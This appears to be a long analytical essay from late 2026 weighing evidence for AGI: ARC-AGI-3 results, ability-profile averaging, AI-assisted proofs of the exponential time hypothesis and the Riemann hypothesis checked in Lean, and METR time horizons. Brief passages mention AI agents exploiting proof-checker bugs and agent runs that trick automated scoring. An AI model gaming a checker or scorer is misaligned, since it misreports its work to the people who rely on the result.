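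But the result did surprise the test's builders, who had expected before the launch that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more moves than a person. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had already dismissed brute-force search as a way to score well, and the low move counts rule it out here. Astra's notes also point away from brute-force search. It recorded each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact algebra-like shorthand that it invented as it played.

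A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some of these tests involve robots or ordinary jobs. One is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found evidence for Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, but concluded that nobody had tested it directly on others. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

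The society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. A company may have several systems that are each remarkable at something but none that can do all of those things. Within days of these claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem, but an unreleased model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it.

Astra's other scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many tests on each model, found that Astra made things up much less often than its predecessor but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. TNW reports that the two models tied on the version of the company's overall index in use when Astra was released. Artificial Analysis replaced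 that version with a harder one the next day.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This challenge is better than most because anyone can take it up, but someone would have to define "trivial" beforehand.

### General ability or targeted effort?

ARC Prize's own account of its earlier tests gives reason to doubt that high scores on them show general ability. In 2025 the best entry in its ARC-AGI-2 contest, under a tight limit on computing cost, scored 24%. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2. A month later the same model scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. If the 77% had measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the model would probably have scored higher on the newer test.

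Chollet and his colleagues think that AI companies trained their models heavily on ARC-like puzzles, whether or not they meant to. A company could easily ask a model to invent and solve more puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the working that led to correct answers, and repeat this millions of times. The puzzles in a private test would then not really be new to the model, because it would have practised on very similar ones.

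Their evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives ARC's puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each number stood for. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. This shows fairly clearly that the model had learned from ARC data. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that, since any model trained on the web would have had the older, public puzzles in its training data.

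ARC Prize, however, argues that its first test detected the arrival of reasoning models when other benchmarks missed it, and that scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose as coding tools became useful to people. The timing fits, though ARC Prize makes the tests and so is not the best judge of how well they predict. The drop from 77% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 also overstates how poorly the models' abilities carried over, because part of it came from failures of memory. ARC-AGI-3 games require memory between moves, which ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not, and OpenAI's July experiment showed that much of the trouble lay in the harness.

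ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make practice less useful. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different. Two games counted as too alike if one short program could solve both. But a company can still build thousands of its own games to train on, and ARC Prize promises only to discount targeted training "to the extent possible", because it can't inspect what OpenAI trained Astra on.

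Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different complaint, that Astra's record scores rely on heavily tuned prompts. That complaint doesn't apply very well to ARC-AGI-3, since ARC Prize ran the tests itself and its policy is to give every model the same short prompt.

Astra's result is therefore moderate evidence that AGI is near. The result would be likely if AGI were near, but AI systems beat two earlier ARC tests within a year or two of serious attention and AGI didn't follow either time, so nobody should have been very confident that the third would remain unbeaten if AGI were far away. The result is stronger evidence than the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores because the games require players to explore, guess the goal and change their minds, and because the efficiency result went against the designers' stated expectation.

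A better test of general ability would be Astra's score on a new kind of benchmark before any company could prepare for it. ARC Prize is working on a successor that may cover open-ended invention. If Astra did well on it as soon as it was released, targeted training would be a much less plausible explanation for its earlier score.

### Ten abilities and one total

ARC-AGI-3 covers one part of intelligence. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues covers ten abilities and gives a separate score for each, which together form an ability profile, as well as a total. The table breaks down the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with up to 10 points for each ability.

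| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Unlike a usual benchmark, the scheme has no fixed set of questions. It describes narrow skills with examples, and anyone can check by hand whether a system has them, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train for the exact questions, but it also leaves more to the marker's judgement.

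The tasks for long-term memory storage include recalling the gist of a story or film, following a user's preferences over time without reminders, and repeating a short text exactly after a delay. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 has little bearing on this kind of memory, because the adapter gave the model a memory that lasted for only one game, which a typical tester played for less than ten minutes. The benchmark does not measure whether a model can keep what it learns for weeks.

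Hendrycks and his co-authors published these scores in October 2025, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The widely repeated 57% therefore describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Examples of particular failures can go out of date even faster. In April 2026, Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?* listed finishing *Pokémon* among the things leading models couldn't do. By July, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one of the *Pokémon* games using only the screen images.

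GPT-5 lost three points on on-the-spot reasoning, two for finding underlying rules and one for "adaptation", which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman called saturated because of Astra's success at its games, tests much the same things. Even if Astra earned full marks on both, the total would rise only from 57% to 60%.

### How much should a zero count?

Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average of the ability scores to get the total, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires somewhere to store what was learned. He thinks the total should fall sharply when any essential ability is missing.

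The geometric mean of ten ability scores is the tenth root of their product. If a model scores 63.3% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its plain average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero. The geometric mean would stay at zero even if the other nine scores rose to 100%.

Neither answer is satisfactory. A model with no lasting memory is worse off than 57% suggests, but it isn't equivalent to a model that can do nothing at all. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness, *p*:

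average at strictness *p* = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

The *s* values are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the result is their plain average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and at −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this a coherence score.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
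|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published 57% because he used an earlier set of figures. The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, so he gets 16% only by replacing each zero with 10⁻⁶. Replacing it with 1% instead would give a geometric mean of about 39%. The result therefore depends largely on the value he substitutes for the model's zero in memory.

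The coherence score is less sensitive to the floor, but it heavily penalizes a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% with Hendrycks's method and only about 36% with Fourati's. Someone who wants to know how many of the abilities exist will find the 90% more informative, while an employer wondering whether the system could hold down a job might prefer the 36%.

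Small improvements can also look like large ones. Fourati imagines a later model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score has risen from zero to 30%. The plain average rises by three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. That increase is justified if a lack of lasting memory holds back all the other abilities. Otherwise, it makes a modest memory feature look like most of the progress needed to reach AGI. The formula can't show which is true, because that depends on how much the other abilities need memory in practice.

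As outside evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because it comes from one model and one test. Within months, other models scored several times higher on ARC-AGI-2, though no one has shown that they had gained the lasting memory whose absence kept GPT-5's coherence score down.

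A deeper problem with strict averages is that the result depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing because it recognised speech well and produced it fairly well, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling apart the sounds that make up words. Fourati points out that a geometric mean of these parts would be close to zero, and concludes that even his 24% is generous. But anyone would score zero on something if their abilities were divided finely enough. Many well-educated adults, for example, have almost no musical judgement. Using a strict average therefore requires first deciding which abilities are essential, which can't be done by mathematics alone.

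### DeepMind's proposal

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the dispute over weighting by not proposing a total score. Their 2026 framework also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are not separate abilities in Hendrycks's list of ten, although his reasoning tests include working out what other people believe.

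The bigger change is in how they would measure people. Hendrycks and colleagues decide what a well-educated adult should be able to do and give a system marks for doing it. Burnell and colleagues would give their representative sample of adults the same tasks, instructions and tools as the system, then report what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The tasks would be private, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues would also report how uncertain each score is, since a model can give quite different answers to the same question on different tries.

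They suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably cope well in many real situations. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but such a system would still be more evenly capable than most people.

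On the question that ARC-AGI-3 raised, they favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and memory, because that is what people use and because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and the rest begins. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

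So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of invented systems, and they say good tests are lacking for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning. They also say researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

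## Discoveries in mathematics and science

An open problem has no known answer for a system to copy, so solving one is better evidence of ability than a test score or a prepared demonstration. The strength of this evidence still depends on who did which part of the work, who checked the result, and how many other problems the same system failed to solve. These questions became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies announced a series of mathematical results that ended with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

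### Problems that only looked open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Bloom had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

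Searching a scattered literature is useful, as Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued in defending the result, but it isn't the same as solving a problem. A model trained on much of published mathematics might also reproduce a forgotten proof without anyone recognising it, so someone has to check that an "open" problem hasn't already been solved. This is less of a worry with famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, because other mathematicians would have noticed an accepted proof.

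Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, later gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open Erdős problems, and Astra solved two within the fixed budget. OpenAI had reported a score of 97.6% for the same model on very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The two solutions are still impressive, because mathematicians had solved none of the 68, and a larger budget might have produced more. Epoch also counted the 66 failures, so readers can see the success rate. A company that announced only the two solutions could have told the truth without revealing that rate.

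### What a proof checker certifies

AI systems now write proofs that are too long for a person to referee, so companies often publish them in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from basic axioms by fixed rules. As the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, this checking is an older and much more literal kind of computing than a language model's.

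If the kernel accepts a proof, the steps establish the theorem written in the code, but the kernel doesn't check whether that theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right at first glance, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

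People must also look for added assumptions. Lean lets a user declare a new axiom, even a false one, or skip part of a proof with the command "sorry". *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something, tells them to print every axiom their proof depends on. The list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows why these checks matter. The company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and fewer than half came with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of the 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 whose Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's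 corollaries.

OpenAI never claimed that every file covered the main result. In mid-November nobody had yet systematically checked many of the remaining files, though the blog's author had no reason to expect them to fail. The figure of 722 is therefore a count of manuscripts, and the number of confirmed discoveries is smaller by an unknown amount. The count also excludes problems the model tried and failed to solve.

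The kernel itself can have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them, and his team published two reports on such flaws in August. Some people feared that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still developed a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that its checking method never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Running several checkers written in different languages adds protection, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

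### The exponential time hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all takes twice as long with each extra variable. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that every method needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than 1. Researchers have relied on ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

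On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function cⁿ with c > 1. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI dates the proof to 16 October and its own Lean check to the following day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but one still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

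Anthropic announced its own disproof the same day. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every choice only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever write down such a problem. The disproof still holds because the hypothesis is about what happens as the number of variables, n, grows without limit. For example, a hypothetical method that takes 2 to the power of 1,000√n steps would be slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps until n reaches a million, and faster after that.

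Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, treated the matter as settled a day after the announcement. The specialists Impagliazzo and Paturi were more careful. They are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, and the three wrote that nobody should take their involvement as certification. They also asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that they had not given a verdict as of 7 November.

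The proof and the Lean code are public, so reviewers can run the check themselves. They still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem, which is harder here than for a statement about whole numbers because the code must also define what counts as a step of computation. OpenAI's other announcements that day are harder to judge. One was of a rigorous construction of certain quantum field theories, but the full text was not public at the time.

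### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Up to a trillion, the estimate is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. Riemann proposed that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from a known series of zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

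Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method needed a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a long chain of transformations.

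An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps:

1. The hard part puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes.
2. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push those sums over the limit, so there can't be one.
3. The zeros in question lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is ½, so there can't be any on the other side either.

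The estimate comes from a conflict between divisibility and size, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains. A whole number divisible by a million, for example, is either zero or at least a million in size. The proof builds far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large.

The statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the files on the day of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that independent checkers accepted the full proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities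 declared "full confidence" the next day, having used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had written much of con-leche under Breitner's supervision. Lean's own kernel and other independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Without those other checks, Claude's involvement would be a concern.

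Most of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version the next day, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By then, Alpöge had admitted he was joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 pages.

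Mathematicians were much closer to verifying the proof than to understanding it. In late November, Rubinstein's explanation was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and no one had independently reviewed either in full. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation but left the key arithmetic bound unproved.

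So by early December there was very little reason to doubt that the theorem was true, but much work remained to explain why. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing is weak evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It couldn't have awarded the prize before late 2028, however good the proof was.

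On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a follow-up result, saying it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. The Lean check is weaker here because the code compiles but, according to Root.cz, assumes three theorems from the literature without proving them. Somebody still has to confirm that Axiom copied those theorems into Lean correctly.

### Who made the discovery?

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't show who thought of it. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since childhood and had spent years learning tools he might need for it. He writes that he guided the work to a promising starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them draws on a machine-written summary. The public account of what Claude did therefore comes from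 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and partly from Claude.

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, and that Claude clearly wasn't working on its own. It is unclear how far Claude would have got with an ordinary number theorist, or with nobody. Complete logs would help show this, as would repeating the experiment on other problems with partners of different ability. The answer matters for definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, that require a system to work without anyone directing it.

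Attribution is harder still in laboratory science, where a result depends on data that somebody had to collect. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

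Both accounts could be true. Claude may have identified something in the findings that the group had missed, but that would have been the last step of a long investigation, and people would deserve most of the credit for the earlier steps. To measure Claude's share, we would need to know what the group had already concluded and exactly what it told the model. If the group had already described the main idea, the episode would be closer to GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems than to the Riemann proof.

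Work on the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, shows how information can leak between rivals. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or whether those solutions can break down. Alpöge had worked on it for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On 31 August he posted two cryptic words that people at OpenAI took to mean that Anthropic had solved a prize problem. The next day, OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing to work. About a week later, it announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted related papers the same day.

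The institute's official wording allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown, so the "forced version" isn't necessarily an easier substitute. But in November Hindustan Times still counted only one of the seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved, and OpenAI's solution is best treated as a claim until mathematicians accept it. Even if the proof is right and the agents wrote all of it, they didn't choose the problem unaided. A rumour that a rival has succeeded is valuable because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth an enormous budget. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which Bubeck called "false and inflammatory".

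Some discoveries are easier to check, although credit for them can still be disputed. In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra. Anyone can test a counterexample of that sort by doing the calculation.

### Musk and LeCun on the Riemann proof

On 22 November Elon Musk replied to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, adding "Welcome to the Singularity". He named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car everywhere and in all conditions. He said most 17-year-olds learn to do this in 20 hours of practice, while companies had billions of hours of driving data. He added that robots couldn't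 come close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

Musk gave no argument for the conclusion in his post, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, offered one a few days later. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that proving the Riemann hypothesis took more intellectual power than anything people have ever done, so an AI that can do it must have enough intelligence for nearly every other field. He concedes that models may still lack particular knowledge, context and know-how, but says "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

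This assumes that a task that is harder for people is also harder for machines, which was the mistake people made about chess. Mathematics also differs from most work in that a computer can check the result, so a system can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that works, whereas a manager can't rerun a company's year to find the best decisions. Wang's concession is also a large one, since context and know-how may be most of what an employer pays for.

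However, the comparison with chess is unfair in one respect, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about law. The announcement didn't say which version of Claude Alpöge had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so customers may not have the same one. But the proof combined ideas from distant parts of number theory, which seems hard to do with a narrow trick.

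The proof also came much sooner than people expected. Some forecasters had thought the hypothesis would remain unproven until 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. This surprise favours "near" over "far" less strongly if an AI's mathematical ability can far exceed its other abilities. The results of 2026 suggest that it can, so the proof is weaker evidence of general ability than Wang thinks.

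LeCun's argument has a better logical form, because a claim of generality covers a whole range of tasks and one clear failure within that range refutes it. Its weakness is that his examples may fall outside the range. Driving and housework need a body, or at least fast control of a machine, and several definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Someone who accepts one of those definitions can agree with everything LeCun says about robots and still think AGI has arrived.

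LeCun's comparison of practice times also needs care. One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The reader is right, because a new driver already knows how to see, judge speed and guess what a pedestrian will do. But AI models also have a great deal of training before they start a new task. The fair comparison is between the practice each needs after that general training, and there LeCun probably still has a point.

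Another reader replied that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Robotaxis do carry passengers, but LeCun had said only that cars can't yet drive themselves everywhere. A better objection is that LeCun contrasted Claude's success with the failures of cars that Claude doesn't drive, and those failures don't show what Claude could learn.

His argument would be much harder to answer if his example didn't require a body. Someone could give the model behind the Riemann proof an unfamiliar office job that most people pick up in 20 hours, with the same instructions and the same chance to ask questions. If the model still couldn't do the job after 20 hours, or had to relearn it from scratch the following week, its lack of a body wouldn't explain the failure.

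## Performance on real work

Employers want finished work, and there is usually no proof checker to confirm that it is right. Performance on paid work is therefore more directly relevant to some definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, than performance on games or theorems. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates a system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Time horizons have grown very quickly, but AI systems have done much worse on ordinary jobs.

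### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version in use in mid-2026:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
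2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps, tries each task six times. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

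The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *T*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is small, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't cover all two-hour tasks. The people METR timed were new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project.

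### The trend and its ceiling

GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The faster pace became clearer when METR added longer tasks in January 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

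By then METR had few tasks left that the models could not solve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

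METR published a new measurement on 20 November, using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November measurement shows no sign of that yet.

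The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, however. If the estimates are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. If the proportional error grows with task length, the doubling time is wrong too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's chart, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

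Some doublings on the chart may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Half the time

A 50% success rate would be poor for an employee, so a natural question is how short a task must be before the system does it reliably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

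chance of success = ½ to the power (*t* ÷ *T*)

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original task set. For an 80% chance of success, *t* ÷ *T* must be about 0.32, because ½ to the power 0.32 is about 0.8, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes. METR's estimate on the same tasks was 27 minutes. The table adds GPT-5, using METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

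| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure were constant per minute | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

On a 27-minute task, Ord's model predicts that Claude Opus 4.5 would fail about one time in sixteen, while METR's curve predicts one time in five. So the length of a task explains only some of the failures. It also matters whether Claude can do every part of the task, and a long task may be easier in that respect than a short one.

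METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks, a 50% success rate reflects the share that the model can do, and trying again won't help with the others.

A model's best performance is therefore a poor guide to its general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 can finish a five-hour task, but it fails half-hour tasks often enough that somebody has to check its work. An employee who could do the long job would rarely fail one of the short ones. The better-known horizon, at 50% success, can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5's was about twice as long as GPT-5's, but their horizons at 80% were almost the same.

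The 80% figures are estimates from a fitted curve, so the size of the gap is approximate. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. He is right that reliability at those levels is unmeasured, and much paid work depends on reliability that high.

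### Work that a program can't score

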